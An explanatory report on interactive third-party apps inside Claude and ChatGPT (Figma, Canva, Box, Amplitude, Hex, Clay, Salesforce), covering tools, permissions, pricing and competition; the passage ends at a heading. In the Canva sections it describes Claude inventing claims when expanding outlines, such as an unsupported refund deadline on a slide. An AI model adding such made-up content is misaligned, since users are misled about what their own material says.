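Figma's main product is an editor in which designers draw the screens of apps and websites. The January app makes diagrams in FigJam, the company's online whiteboard, and doesn't change those drawings. Users can start from a written prompt, a PDF, an image or a screenshot, according to Nicastro's *Figma Integrates Anthropic’s Claude to Generate Diagrams Inside FigJam*.

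Figma's `generate_diagram` tool accepts only Mermaid, a simple text language for describing diagrams in which `A --> B` means an arrow from box A to box B. Claude therefore has to convert whatever the user supplies into Mermaid first. If a user uploads a photo of a whiteboard, Claude writes down the boxes and arrows it finds. Figma then converts the text into an editable FigJam file, and the diagram appears in the chat. The new diagram should have the same content as the photo, but probably not the same arrangement.

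Figma publishes instructions for AI models that use its diagram tool. The May 2026 version lists five types of diagram: flow charts, Gantt charts (schedules with a bar for each task), sequence diagrams, state diagrams and maps of database tables. Models should turn down requests for mind maps, pie charts and several other types. The tool draws Gantt charts without colours and leaves notes out of sequence diagrams without warning.

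The tool also can't edit a finished diagram. To correct one label, Claude has to regenerate the whole diagram, or the user has to edit it by hand in FigJam. Each new attempt creates another file in the user's drafts unless Claude specifies an existing file, in which case the tool adds the new diagram to that file without replacing the old one. Figma wants Claude to stop after two unsuccessful attempts and either ask what is wrong or suggest that the user edit the diagram.

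A separate tool, `use_figma`, can add sticky notes and colours or delete an old diagram. Anthropic's directory page for the Figma connector doesn't list it, so people in an ordinary Claude chat may not have it.

Most of the tools on that page are for programmers. They read a product design so that an AI agent can write matching code. `get_design_context`, for example, supplies the layout and components of a selected part of a design, and `get_variable_defs` supplies its variables, such as standard colours. In Claude, the screenshot tool returns a description of the design instead of a picture. Figma also has a desktop connector that offers similar tools and logs in through the Figma program on the user's computer.

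In February 2026, Figma and Anthropic released a feature that turns screens built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into layers that designers can edit in Figma, as Mauricio B. reported in *Figma and Anthropic launch Code to Canvas for editable AI-generated designs*. Users can also make flow charts without Figma, using the whiteboards Anthropic has offered since November, according to its announcement, *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026).

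### Canva: from an outline to a branded deck

Canva is an online service for making presentations, posters and social media posts. Its connector for Claude dates from July 2025 and gained the ability to apply a company's branding in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Canva becomes the design layer inside Claude with new Anthropic partnership*. Canva told TechDefused that Claude was the first AI assistant with this ability (*Canva adds on-brand design generation inside Claude*).

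Canva's instructions for AI models describe how to make a presentation using a Brand Kit, a set of colours, fonts and logos that a company has saved in Canva. The user types an outline or points Claude to an existing Canva document. Claude looks up the user's Brand Kits and, if there are several, asks which one to use. It then writes a plan that gives each slide a title, a goal, three to six bullet points, a suggested visual and speaker notes.

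Canva's own AI turns the plan into several designs, which may take up to 60 seconds, according to Canva's *Usage policy*. The user picks one, Canva saves it as an editable deck in her account, and Claude gives her the link.

Claude writes most of the words, and Canva does most of the design. Canva instructs the model to expand a sparse outline "with reasonable content", so a user who types five headings may get slides with claims she never made. Figma instead instructs models to leave a gap and tell the user about it. Canva users can guard against invented claims by asking to see the slide plan before Claude sends it.

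Once the deck exists, Claude can change its text, add pages, resize it or export it as a PDF or PowerPoint file. For anything else, Canva tells users to open the design in its own editor. It is unclear how much users could change by hand in the January interface. Anthropic promised real-time customisation in its launch post, but Canva mentioned live previews only for ChatGPT in its February announcement, according to Manila Bulletin's *Canva integrates Brand Kits into ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). Users probably still needed Canva's editor to drag a picture to a new position, at least until November 2026, when it became possible to open Canva designs beside the chat (Cornelißen, *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva*, 2026).

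Anyone with a Canva account can generate and edit designs this way, but Brand Kits require a paid plan, according to Canva's *MCP tools and rate limits*. Generating a design may also use part of the user's monthly AI allowance. Canva's help pages differ on who can fill a template automatically with data, such as a month's sales figures. One lists the Enterprise plan as a requirement, while Canva's guide to connecting an assistant excludes only the Free and Pro Lite plans.

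### Box: finding, previewing and reading files

Box stores companies' files. Box's *First Look* explains that before the launch, users who asked an AI agent to find a particular diagram often got a description or raw data. With the January app, Claude can show the file itself, which makes it easier to recognise the right slide deck or image.

Box's *Available tools* lists separate tools for showing a file to the user and giving it to Claude: `get_file_preview` returns a preview for the screen, and `get_file_content` returns the file's contents. A contract can therefore be open in the chat while Claude has little more than its name. Claude may have to fetch the text before it can answer a question such as whether clause 12 is unusual.

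Claude can also pass the question to Box AI, Box's service for answering questions about files. Box AI reads the file and returns an answer, with citations when available. This keeps a long document out of Claude's context, but Claude can't check the answer unless it also fetches the text.

Box AI processes only the first megabyte of a file's text, roughly 170,000 words of English. Few contracts are that long, but in a longer file, Box AI could answer a question about the final pages using only the earlier ones. Users also need a Box plan that includes Box AI.

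The `get_file_content` tool sends file contents to the AI application. Box's support page for administrators says the connection works "without exposing raw file content", which is wrong for this tool, though it may be a fair description of Box AI. Box also promises that no files are "permanently shared" with the AI platform. Claude queries Box again for each request, but any text it quotes presumably stays in the chat history, as with Slack messages.

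### How Box's permissions limit Claude

In Box, as in Asana, Claude has the same permissions as the user who signed in, and Box checks them on every request. If a user who can open the "Operations" folder but not the "Salaries" folder asks Claude for the salary list, the search won't find it, even if the user knows the file's exact name.

A file may exist even if a search doesn't find it. When one is missing from the results, Box recommends checking the user's access before assuming the model made a mistake.

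These permissions limit Claude to what the user can open, which may be far more than the task requires. Box warns developers that signing in with their own account doesn't restrict an agent to a single folder. A chief executive who can open almost everything gives Claude the same access, even if she only wants help with one memo.

Box administrators can limit what Claude does with the files by setting a whole group of tools to read-only or by disabling individual tools, which hides them from the AI application.

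### From a Box document to a chart and a deck

Anthropic publishes a walkthrough in which Claude turns a blog post from Google Drive into Canva infographics for the user to choose from. The next example adds Box and Figma.

Maya wants to teach new staff how the shop handles returns. A document in Box contains the procedure: "Customer service checks the purchase date. If the customer bought the item within 30 days, the warehouse collects it. If it is damaged, the manager sets a partial refund. Otherwise, finance refunds the full price."

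A user asks Claude to find a document. Claude chooses the search terms and receives a list of matching files. Two have similar names, so she previews both in the embedded interface, which displays the pages and can handle scrolling without Claude. She chooses the newer document.

Claude now fetches the contents, which puts the whole procedure in its context. A summary from Box AI would take up less space, but it might omit a step that belongs in the chart.

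The model then writes the chart in Mermaid and sends it to Figma:

```
flowchart TD
  request["Customer asks to return an item"] --> checkDate{"Bought within 30 days?"}
  checkDate -->|"Yes"| collect["Warehouse collects the item"]
  collect --> checkDamage{"Damaged?"}
  checkDamage -->|"Yes"| partRefund["Manager sets a partial refund"]
  checkDamage -->|"No"| fullRefund["Finance refunds the full price"]
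```

The first question has no "No" arrow, because the document doesn't cover items bought more than 30 days ago. If Claude follows Figma's instructions, it points out the gap. Maya replies that staff refuse those returns, so Claude adds a line and sends the whole chart again.

The embedded interface displays the finished chart. The model wrote every label but may never have received an image of the chart, so Maya has to check for overlapping lines and cramped text herself, and she opens FigJam to move one box.

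For the deck, the model writes a slide plan from the procedure, which is still in its context, and sends the plan to Canva with the ID of the shop's Brand Kit. Canva returns several designs. Maya compares them on screen and chooses one, and the model needs only the ID of that design.

She then notices a promise of refunds "within five working days" on the fourth slide. Her document gives no deadline, so Claude must have added one when it expanded the outline. She asks Claude to delete the phrase, and it sends the correction to Canva through a tool call.

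Figma's tool gives the user a link to a FigJam board, but a Canva slide needs an image, so a flow chart doesn't move into a Canva deck automatically. The simplest solution is probably to export the chart from FigJam and add it in Canva's editor.

Maya now has three separate versions of the procedure, so if the shop extends the return period to 60 days, she has to update the document, the chart and the deck. Box's permissions apply only to the original file, so anyone who can open the deck can read the procedure on its slides. She should check who has access to the deck before she uses a confidential document this way.

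### New files and existing files

All three apps make it easier to create a file than to change one.

| App | Creating something new | Changing something that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Figma | Claude creates a FigJam file in the user's drafts | Claude generates the diagram again, or the user edits it in FigJam |
| Canva | Claude creates a design in the user's Canva account | Claude edits the design, then saves or cancels the changes |
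| Box | Claude uploads a new file | Claude uploads a complete replacement, if an administrator has allowed this |

Creating a new file is safer than editing an existing one because the original stays unchanged. Canva reduces the risk of editing by grouping changes into a "transaction", which Claude can cancel before saving. This prevents half-finished edits, but users still have to notice any mistakes. For an important deck, they can ask Claude to copy the design and edit the copy.

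In Box, the tool for uploading new files is on by default, but the tool for replacing existing ones is off. In *Claude for Box MCP Integration*, a post on Box's community forum, a user reports getting a permissions error whenever Claude tried to save a new version of a file, even though they had granted it permission to read and write all files. An administrator may not have turned on the replacement tool, but the post doesn't establish the cause.

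Replacing a file through the model is also awkward because the model has to supply the entire contents, even to correct one word. Box later added temporary links, described in *Upload and download binary with MCP*, that move files directly between its storage and the place where an agent runs its code, so the file's data never enters the model's context. The link tools are off by default and don't work for agents that can't run code.

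### Quality and faults

Canva said in February that more than 12 million designs had been made through its MCP server. That figure includes designs made through ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as well as Claude, and it doesn't show how many of them people went on to use. Manila Bulletin's summary also describes users going from a prompt to a "client-ready" design in seconds. This is optimistic, because Canva allows up to 60 seconds just to generate a design, before the user checks the slides.

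A blogger at mejba.me who regularly uses the Canva connector mentions complaints about inconsistent results and attributes much of the difference in quality to the request. The blogger considers "Create an Instagram carousel about AI tools" too vague and says Claude does better with the sort of brief a human designer would need. The blogger also occasionally forgets to switch the connector on for a new conversation, and Claude then describes a design instead of making one.

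## Amplitude, Hex, Clay and Salesforce: company data and sales

A wrong chart of company data can look as convincing as a right one, so users can't judge it by eye as they can a Canva slide. They need to know which data went into it and which system did the calculation. Amplitude, Hex and Clay each divide this work with Claude differently. Anthropic promised a Salesforce app in January, but Salesforce reached Claude in September in a different form.

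Exploring data is probably the strongest case for an interface over text, because one answer usually leads to another question. Suppose a company tracks sign-ups in five regions, through four channels and on three types of device. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible charts before anyone changes the dates. With an interactive chart, a user can reach any of them in a few clicks instead of making a new request. A sudden fall on one Tuesday is also easier to see on a chart than in a paragraph of figures. Text is still quicker for a single number, such as last month's total.

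### Amplitude: building a chart and changing it

Amplitude records what people do in an app or on a website. A company's developers choose which actions to track, such as opening the sign-up page or creating an account, and their software reports each one to Amplitude as an "event". The connector can't collect events itself, so it only helps people whose companies already use Amplitude. Each user signs in with their own account, and Amplitude limits Claude to that account's projects and role.

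Suppose a user asks how many people have signed up each week since March. Claude chooses an event, a date range and any filters, and sends them to Amplitude in a tool call. The tool is probably `query_amplitude_data`, which is listed on Anthropic's *Amplitude* directory page. Amplitude counts the events, and the chart opens in the chat, where the user can adjust its parameters by hand. Nobody has to write SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

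Amplitude is unlikely to have miscounted, so she should check Claude's choices. A company may track both "sign-up started" and "account created", and the first will give a higher number. The chart may also count events instead of people, in which case someone who tries three times counts as three.

Claude can also edit charts and dashboards that colleagues rely on. Amplitude requires a separate permission for this, so a company can let employees use Claude to ask questions but not to make changes.

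### A filter that Claude doesn't know about

The figures in this example are illustrative. Lena runs marketing for a language-learning service, where weekly sign-ups have fallen from 10,000 in April to 8,800 in May. She asks Claude to chart them, and a chart for all regions opens in the chat. She hasn't yet seen the following breakdown of the fall.

| Region | Website, April | Website, May | App, April | App, May |
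|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2,000 | 1,950 | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| Other regions | 3,000 | 1,900 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| All regions | 5,000 | 3,850 | 5,000 | 4,950 |

Lena is responsible for Europe, so she sets the chart's region filter to Europe. The embedded interface fetches the European figures from the server without involving the model, and the line now falls from 4,000 to 3,200. She types, "Is this drop coming from the website or the app?"

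She means the drop in Europe, but the model has only received information about all regions combined. It queries Amplitude again without a region filter and replies that the website accounts for almost all of the drop. That is true across all regions, where the website lost 1,150 sign-ups and the app lost 50, but in Europe the app lost 750 and the website lost 50.

Lena has her team rewrite the European sign-up page, while a fault in the European app keeps turning people away. The website's losses came from other regions, where the company had started sending visitors to the app. Amplitude's numbers were all correct and the reply didn't mention a region, so Lena has little reason to doubt it.

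The app's developer can prevent this mistake by having the interface add each filter change to the model context, which MCP Apps allows but doesn't require. Anthropic tells users they can filter, sort and drill into data, but doesn't explain on its help page whether those changes reach Claude. This may differ from app to app.

Lena's safest option is to name the region in her question. She could also ask Claude to set the filter, since the setting is then in Claude's own tool call. If she asks Claude to include the region and dates in every answer, she can spot a mismatch.

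### Hex: questions for a second AI agent

Data analysts use Hex to write notebooks, which are documents that combine database queries, program code and charts. When a user asks Claude a question about company data, Claude normally passes the question to Hex's own AI agent, which writes the query.

Claude sends the question to Hex's agent in a tool call, which starts a conversation that Hex calls a Thread. The agent picks a database from those the user can access, trying the company's default one first, then writes and runs the queries. This typically takes several minutes. Meanwhile, Claude keeps checking for progress, and the embedded interface shows the agent's steps. Any charts and tables then appear in the chat, and Claude summarises the findings and links to the full Thread in Hex.

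To ask a follow-up question, Claude sends a new prompt to the same Thread, but only after the agent has finished the previous one. Claude may reword the user's question and could drop a condition such as "excluding free trials". Its summary could also leave out a warning from the agent. Users should therefore read the original Thread before relying on an important answer.

If the user has Hex's Editor role, Claude can also use the connector to create a notebook, write its own SQL or Python in it, and have Hex run the code.

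| Route | Who chooses or writes the query | What does the calculation | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude chart | Claude | Amplitude | Event, dates and filters |
| Hex Thread | Hex's agent | The company's database and Hex | The agent's steps, tables and SQL |
| Hex notebook | Claude | The company's database and Hex | The code in the notebook |

Working in the notebook has its own risks. Claude's edits go straight into the draft, which colleagues may have open. Claude may receive only some of a result's rows, although Hex reports the total so Claude can tell when some are missing. After changing a query, Claude has to check that the output comes from the new version, because the old result may still be there.

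### Checking an answer from Hex

In January, Anthropic promised that Hex's answers would come with "interactive charts, tables, and citations". The citations are probably the sources shown in the agent's steps. Hex explains in its launch post that users can open a step to see which tables the agent used and check the SQL. A step may also show a semantic model, a set of definitions from the company's data team, such as what counts as an active customer.

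Suppose the agent reports 5,200 customers for June. A user who can't read SQL can still see whether the agent used the customer table or a list of everyone who ever opened an account, and one who can read it can also see whether the query left out free trials. Either user can also test the agent by asking for a number they already know, such as the May total in a published report.

For a fuller check, a data team can convert the Thread into a notebook and inspect the logic, according to Hex's *Introducing Agent in Slack and MCP*. The charts and steps in the chat expire after 24 hours, so users should save the link to the Thread if they may need it later.

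These checks show how the agent reached its answer, but not what was missing from the data. If administrators mark a database as sensitive, the agent doesn't query it for questions from Claude unless they allow it. If refunds are in such a database, the agent might report revenue without subtracting them. The connector also can't pass a spreadsheet uploaded to Claude on to Hex.

To use Hex in Claude, a person needs a Hex account on a Team or Enterprise plan with at least the Explorer role. Turning off Hex's API access doesn't turn off this connection. To revoke all of a person's access, an administrator has to deactivate their Hex account.

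### Clay: finding people and writing to them

Clay helps sales teams find potential customers. A salesperson can ask Claude for finance leaders who joined a certain company in the last six months, and Clay's results open as a table in the chat. She can filter the table, add details about the people she chooses, and ask for an email to each.

Clay calls adding those details "enrichment". The details can include a person's email address, phone number and work history, or a company's size, funding, hiring and the software it uses. The contacts come from Clay's own database, and further details come from outside data providers. Clay has more than 200 such providers but uses only some of them in Claude.

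Anyone with a free Claude account can start using Clay in Claude, and people who don't have a Clay account get one during setup. Users receive 500 free credits when they first connect, according to Clay's guide. After that, enrichments, which add details such as email addresses, use credits from their Clay plan at the usual rates. Users who run out can still search for people and companies, but they need more credits to add details.

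The guide doesn't list how many credits each item uses, but one of the connector's tools reports how many are left. A user can check the balance before and after enriching one contact.

Clay recommends searching first, then filtering, then enriching. A search in Claude can return up to 100 people, in groups of 20. At an illustrative price of two credits per email address, finding all 100 addresses would cost 200 credits, but narrowing the list to six people first would reduce the cost to 12. Administrators can also set a monthly limit for each employee, and Clay blocks further enrichment once someone reaches it.

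Clay drafts emails from details it has collected, such as a recent product launch or a public post by the recipient. This makes mistakes more embarrassing, because the recipient will notice errors about herself, such as congratulations on a job she left last year. By default, Claude can't use Clay's tool for sending a series of emails, but it can send through Gmail or another email service the user has connected.

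### Privacy rules for sales contacts

Clay's guide covers credits and administrator controls but not privacy law. Finding someone's address in a database doesn't give a company the right to use it, and the rules depend mainly on where the company and the person are.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a named person's work email address. A company that gets her details from someone else needs a legal basis for using them. It also generally has to tell her what data it holds and where it came from, at the latest when it first contacts her. If she objects to direct marketing, the company has to stop. Some countries are stricter about email. Germany, for example, generally requires consent before a company emails advertising, even to another business.

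The United States does not generally require consent for sales emails. The CAN-SPAM Act, which also covers messages to businesses, requires honest subject lines, a postal address and a way to opt out. California's privacy law has also given business contacts rights over their data since 2023, but it applies only to companies above certain thresholds.

If someone asks a company to delete her data, deleting her record in Clay may not be enough, because a copy may remain in an employee's Claude chats.

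### Salesforce: a different product from the one promised

Salesforce's main product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, in which companies record their customers, sales and support cases. In January, Anthropic promised an app that would come through Agentforce 360, Salesforce's platform for AI agents.

Salesforce said at the time that people would be able to trigger Agentforce actions from Claude, with the AI "provided and governed by Salesforce". This would have resembled the Hex integration, in which Hex's own agent does the work and Claude displays the result.

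Access to the data was probably not the main obstacle, because Salesforce (2025) had already released a beta of its hosted MCP servers in October 2025, three months before the promise. In April 2026 it announced Headless 360, which lets other programs use Salesforce's functions without its user interface. Apex Hours' *Claudeforce Explained* describes the product that followed as commercial packaging for this technology.

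Salesforce (2026) announced that product, Salesforce in Claude, on 26 August as part of a partnership called Claudeforce. At first, only selected pilot customers could use it. According to Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude*, the beta release followed on 15 September, almost eight months after the January promise. Anthropic still described the product as a beta on 10 November, when it listed it beside plugins from NetSuite and Workday.

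Salesforce in Claude is a plugin, a package that adds connections and ready-made instructions to Claude. Its 37 sets of instructions, which Anthropic calls skills, cover jobs such as preparing for a sales call, reviewing unfinished deals and updating customer records. *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026) describes it as a plugin for Claude Cowork.

The plugin gives Claude more of the work than the January plan did. Claude does the reasoning, while Salesforce supplies the data and applies the company's rules to each action. Claude also generates the interactive views, including a dashboard of the seller's accounts and deals, whereas Amplitude's and Hex's own developers design their interfaces. Anthropic's help page doesn't list Salesforce among the interactive connectors, but the list is incomplete and also omits monday.com.

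If Claude's dashboard shows a seller $400,000 in deals closing this quarter, for example, Claude may have added up the amounts or decided which deals to include, so she can check the total against the same report in Salesforce. Claude updates Salesforce only after she approves the change, so she can also catch a wrong amount before her colleagues see it.

Anthropic's directory also has a separate Salesforce connector, which is in beta too. Anthropic's *Salesforce* page lists four tools: `discover`, `describe`, `dispatch` and `dispatch_readonly`. Judging by their names, Claude finds an available operation, reads how it works and then runs it, with a separate tool for operations that change nothing. If so, a company could allow `dispatch_readonly` and require approval for `dispatch`.

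## Apps in ChatGPT: OpenAI's earlier launch and the competition between the two

OpenAI launched "apps in ChatGPT" on 6 October 2025, letting users open other companies' apps in a conversation almost four months before Claude users could. This was OpenAI's third attempt to bring outside services into its chatbot. The launch was mainly for consumers, while Anthropic started with office software.

### Plugins and the GPT Store

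OpenAI introduced the first ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. A plugin let the model query an outside service, such as a flight search, and use the answer in its reply. Users had to choose plugins beforehand, and the results were mostly text and links. OpenAI stopped users from starting new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and closed the feature on 9 April, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (Timms, 2026).

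By then OpenAI had moved on to GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for one purpose with their own instructions and files. It opened a GPT Store in January 2024 and promised to pay some builders based on how much people used their GPTs. OpenAI is now retiring GPTs for at least some large customers. Affected Enterprise accounts lost the ability to create new ones on 26 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Some customers can move a GPT's instructions and files into a plugin, a term OpenAI has brought back with a different meaning.

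### The October 2025 launch

Unlike the old plugins, the new apps could show a service's own interface in the chat. The first seven came from Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow, an American property site. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) gives the example of a user discussing a house purchase. ChatGPT suggests opening Zillow, and the user then browses homes within her budget on an interactive map.

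Only Canva and Figma were also among Claude's nine launch apps. OpenAI planned to add eleven more partners, including Uber, Target and OpenTable, so it was clearly focused more on everyday life than on workplace tools. It opened apps first to personal accounts, including free ones, and gave Business, Enterprise and Edu customers a preview on 13 November. Anthropic started with paying customers, including companies, and let free users in later. OpenAI's launch excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

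OpenAI released a preview of the Apps SDK on the same day. The MCP Apps specification incorrectly dates the SDK to November 2025, a month after the preview.

### A directory and a change of name

On 17 December 2025, OpenAI began accepting apps from any developer and opened a directory where users could search for them. Developers must submit details of the MCP server, testing guidance, text for the listing, and the countries where the app should be available (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI reviews each app before listing it. The first approved apps were due to appear gradually from early 2026.

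TechCity reported that OpenAI renamed its existing connectors "apps" at the same time. The word then covered both a plain link to Google Drive and Zillow's map, so a count of ChatGPT apps doesn't show how many have an interface.

OpenAI changed the name again in July 2026, when it merged the app directory with the plugins for Codex, its programming agent. Existing apps moved over without having to be resubmitted, according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT/Codex merge, OpenAI combines Apps and plugins, all based on MCP*. In OpenAI's current terms, an app connects ChatGPT to an outside service, and a plugin is a package that can contain apps, written instructions called skills, or both.

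OpenAI went further at DevDay, its developer conference, on 29 September 2026, when it introduced "plugin extensions". These let developers add an icon to ChatGPT's sidebar that opens their app in full screen. Users can ask ChatGPT for help while they work in the app. Extensions can also open and edit certain files, or let users mention a specific item from the app in a prompt.

Some plugins can also start work while the user is away. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists new Gmail messages, new Slack channel messages and GitHub activity as possible triggers. A user could have ChatGPT draft a reply whenever a customer writes in a certain Slack channel. If an action needs her approval, the task pauses until she has reviewed it.

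### What happened to buying things in ChatGPT

OpenAI had launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, shortly before the apps. A shopper could ask ChatGPT to recommend a birthday present, confirm the delivery details and pay a participating shop without leaving the conversation. The shop handled delivery, returns and customer support. OpenAI planned to support the underlying payment standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in apps too.

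OpenAI abandoned the original Instant Checkout feature in March 2026, after what Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) calls "lackluster results". Few shops had taken part. Shopify, which runs online shops for millions of merchants, told investors that month that only about a dozen of them were selling through AI tools. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* noted that this count included merchants selling through Google's and Microsoft's assistants.

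Shoppers were reluctant too, researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) puts the buy button's conversion rate below 1 per cent, against an industry average of 3 to 4 per cent. The comparison may be a little harsh, because someone asking a chatbot for ideas is probably further from a purchase than someone already on a shop's website.

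Chris Jones of PSE Consulting told TechRound that the retreat wasn't a failure of AI shopping, and pointed to how ambitious the integration had been. Shopify kept supplying its merchants' products to ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back*, so people could still find them there and buy them elsewhere.

OpenAI planned instead to let retailers sell through their own ChatGPT apps, which gave them more control but also more work. In March, only the grocery service Instacart had a checkout inside its app. Shopify had decided not to build one, and Etsy had no date for one. Walmart, which called the original checkout "rudimentary", planned to bring in its own shopping assistant, Sparky. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* later found that ChatGPT apps could technically take payments, but most merchants seemed to send customers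 to their own sites to pay.

OpenAI has since allowed some transactions that are riskier than buying groceries. Adults with a US-registered ChatGPT account can use certain plugins to trade assets, and OpenAI's help pages describe one from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The user has to confirm each trade in a step that the financial company controls, so a saved permission in ChatGPT isn't enough.

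Anthropic doesn't support purchases in the app views that open in a Claude chat, so a shop with the same app in ChatGPT and Claude would have to send its Claude customers elsewhere to pay. Few people used Instant Checkout, so Anthropic probably hasn't lost much by this so far.

### The two products compared

| | ChatGPT, October 2025 | Claude, January 2026 | ChatGPT, late 2026 | Claude, late 2026 |
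|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of apps | Mostly travel, music, housing and courses | Office work | Consumer and office services, some financial trading | Over 950 servers in the directory by July, with or without an interface |
| Audience | Over 800 million users | Not given | 1.2 billion users a week | No matching figure |
| Plans and regions | Free, Go, Plus and Pro; not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK | Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise | Directory on every plan; apps vary by plan and region | Free and paid plans |
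| Review of apps | OpenAI worked with chosen partners | Curated directory; users could add unverified servers | Review before public listing; extra badge for some plugins | As in January |
| Purchases | Promised for later | None among the announced uses | In some apps; most shops link to their own sites | Not in views that open in a chat |
| Developer revenue | Details promised for later | From the service's own customers | From the service's own customers; no revenue share announced | From the service's own customers |
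| Opening an app | Name it or accept a suggestion | Switch it on, and Claude shows it when relevant | ChatGPT uses installed plugins when relevant; also @ mentions and sidebar icons | As in January, with fuller views since November |
| Technical standard | Apps SDK, which extended MCP | MCP Apps | MCP Apps and ChatGPT's own functions | MCP Apps |

The products have become more alike since January. ChatGPT now has the office tools and administrator controls that companies expect, and free Claude users can connect apps. Audience and purchases are still the clearest differences.

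OpenAI gives its "Verified" badge to plugins from selected developers after checking their quality, reliability and usefulness, but tells companies that the badge doesn't replace their own security review.

An app in ChatGPT may also receive more information about the user than her request contains. Suppose she has switched on Memory, which lets ChatGPT remember facts between conversations. If she asks Canva for a flyer for "my business", Canva may be told that she runs a dog-walking service. This saves her typing, but she may not remember telling ChatGPT about the business. For personal accounts, OpenAI may train its models on information from connected apps if the user's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. It doesn't do so by default for business customers.

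### Why competitors wrote one standard

OpenAI gave up fairly little by agreeing to MCP Apps. It had based the Apps SDK on MCP from the beginning and published it as open source, so that apps could run in any product that adopted the same approach. Anthropic probably gained more at first. Developers were already building for ChatGPT's 800 million users, and a common format let them bring their apps to Claude with little extra work.

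OpenAI's launch also helped MCP-UI, the smaller project that preceded it. Ido Salomon had presented the idea at an early summit but attracted little support. OpenAI released the Apps SDK four days later, and people took notice of his idea, according to an account of the keynote that Salomon and Liad Yosef gave at the 2026 Model Context Protocol developer summit. The joint proposal for MCP Apps followed about a month later.

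The standard covers how an app appears and communicates, but not which app a chatbot recommends. If someone asks ChatGPT for a hotel in Lisbon, both Booking.com and Expedia could handle the request, and ChatGPT's choice may decide which of them gets the booking. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was experimenting with suggestions based on the conversation, the user's preferences and how people use each app. Sharing the standard spared OpenAI and Anthropic the expense of duplicating it, while each kept control of its recommendations, directory and commercial terms, which could earn it money.

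TechInformed argued in January that a common standard would shift competition from whether a model can connect to a tool towards identity, permissions and administrators' oversight. Some of OpenAI's later work fits this prediction. In June 2026, the company let users choose whether an app should always ask for permission, ask before making changes, or ask only before important changes.

The standard also helps each company attract the other's developers. OpenAI publishes a guide to converting a Claude Code plugin or a Claude connector into a ChatGPT plugin.

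### What a developer can reuse

The standard's maintainers promised support in ChatGPT for the last week of January 2026, but OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* lists it under February. A developer can now use the same MCP server, web page and basic messages in both ChatGPT and Claude.

OpenAI has replaced some of its own mechanisms with the shared ones. In May 2026, ChatGPT began supplying its colours in the standard format. In July, OpenAI deprecated its own setting for hiding a tool from the model and told developers to use the MCP Apps setting instead.

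Other functions still work only in ChatGPT. Developers reach them through `window.openai`, a set of commands that ChatGPT provides to an app's page. In a photo-retouching app, for example, `window.openai.selectFiles()` lets the user pick a photo from her ChatGPT file library, and `window.openai.uploadFile()` can save the finished picture there. These commands aren't part of MCP Apps, so the app has to check whether they exist and offer another way to choose a photo in Claude. The retouching tools and most of the page can stay the same.

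The developer also has to set up sign-in for each product, submit the app to two directories and follow two sets of rules. An icon in ChatGPT's sidebar is no use in Claude. In January, the Model Context Protocol project promised developers an app that works in several products "without writing a single line of client-specific code". That may be true of a simple chart, but an app that uses ChatGPT's extra features will need code written for ChatGPT.

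### Support in other products

Two other hosts supported MCP Apps at the January launch: Goose, an open-source AI agent from the payments company Block, and the test version of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. By April 2026, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Postman did too. All three are mainly for programmers, so ChatGPT and Claude were still the only general-purpose chatbots among the hosts that the maintainers named.

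Microsoft owns two of the early hosts, GitHub and Visual Studio Code. Harald Kirschner, a product manager for Visual Studio Code, said that an interface helps when the user has to decide or select something in the middle of a task. Both products are for programming, so Microsoft's support in them doesn't show what it plans for Word or Excel.

Google was more cautious. The team behind Antigravity, a programming tool from Google DeepMind, said in January only that it would "explore" MCP Apps, and no Google product was among the hosts named in April. Google's Gemini app had 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, according to Forrester, so support in Gemini would reach far more potential users than support in another programming tool. JetBrains and Amazon Web Services also expressed interest in January without promising a date.

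Block's Andrew Harvard expects people to work through one trusted agent instead of switching between separate assistants inside each product, which is why a company might welcome apps inside chatbots. An embedded interface preserves a software maker's design and brand, which disappear when a chatbot reports the same data as text, but the customer still spends the day in another company's product.

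### How much people use the apps

OpenAI reported over 800 million ChatGPT users when the apps launched, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion a week. These totals measure how many people a developer could reach through ChatGPT, but not how many of them open an app. The 1.2 billion total is consistent with 12 million people opening an app each week (1 per cent of users) or with 1.2 million (0.1 per cent).

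Some evidence suggests that the share is small. Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, summarizes a September 2026 analysis by the news site TechCrunch, which found that ChatGPT had not yet fulfilled its potential as a place to find and use apps. OpenAI seems to agree, since it used DevDay to improve its recommendations. Still, at least one service attracted real use, with 12 million Canva designs made across several chatbots by February.

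Developers have had to follow many changes since October 2025, but OpenAI kept existing apps working, which it hadn't done for its 2023 plugins. Retailers fared worse, because those that had prepared for Instant Checkout had to decide within months whether to build a whole app instead.

Dots, one of the latest products, are always-on agents from OpenAI that can use plugins on a user's behalf. Shipper (2026) tested them in *Vibe Check* and found them useful enough to become a habit, but ran into permission problems and lost messages, and advised most readers to wait a week or two. The test lasted only a few days and took place before the public release, so it is weak evidence of how Dots work now.

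### Will chat be the next app platform?

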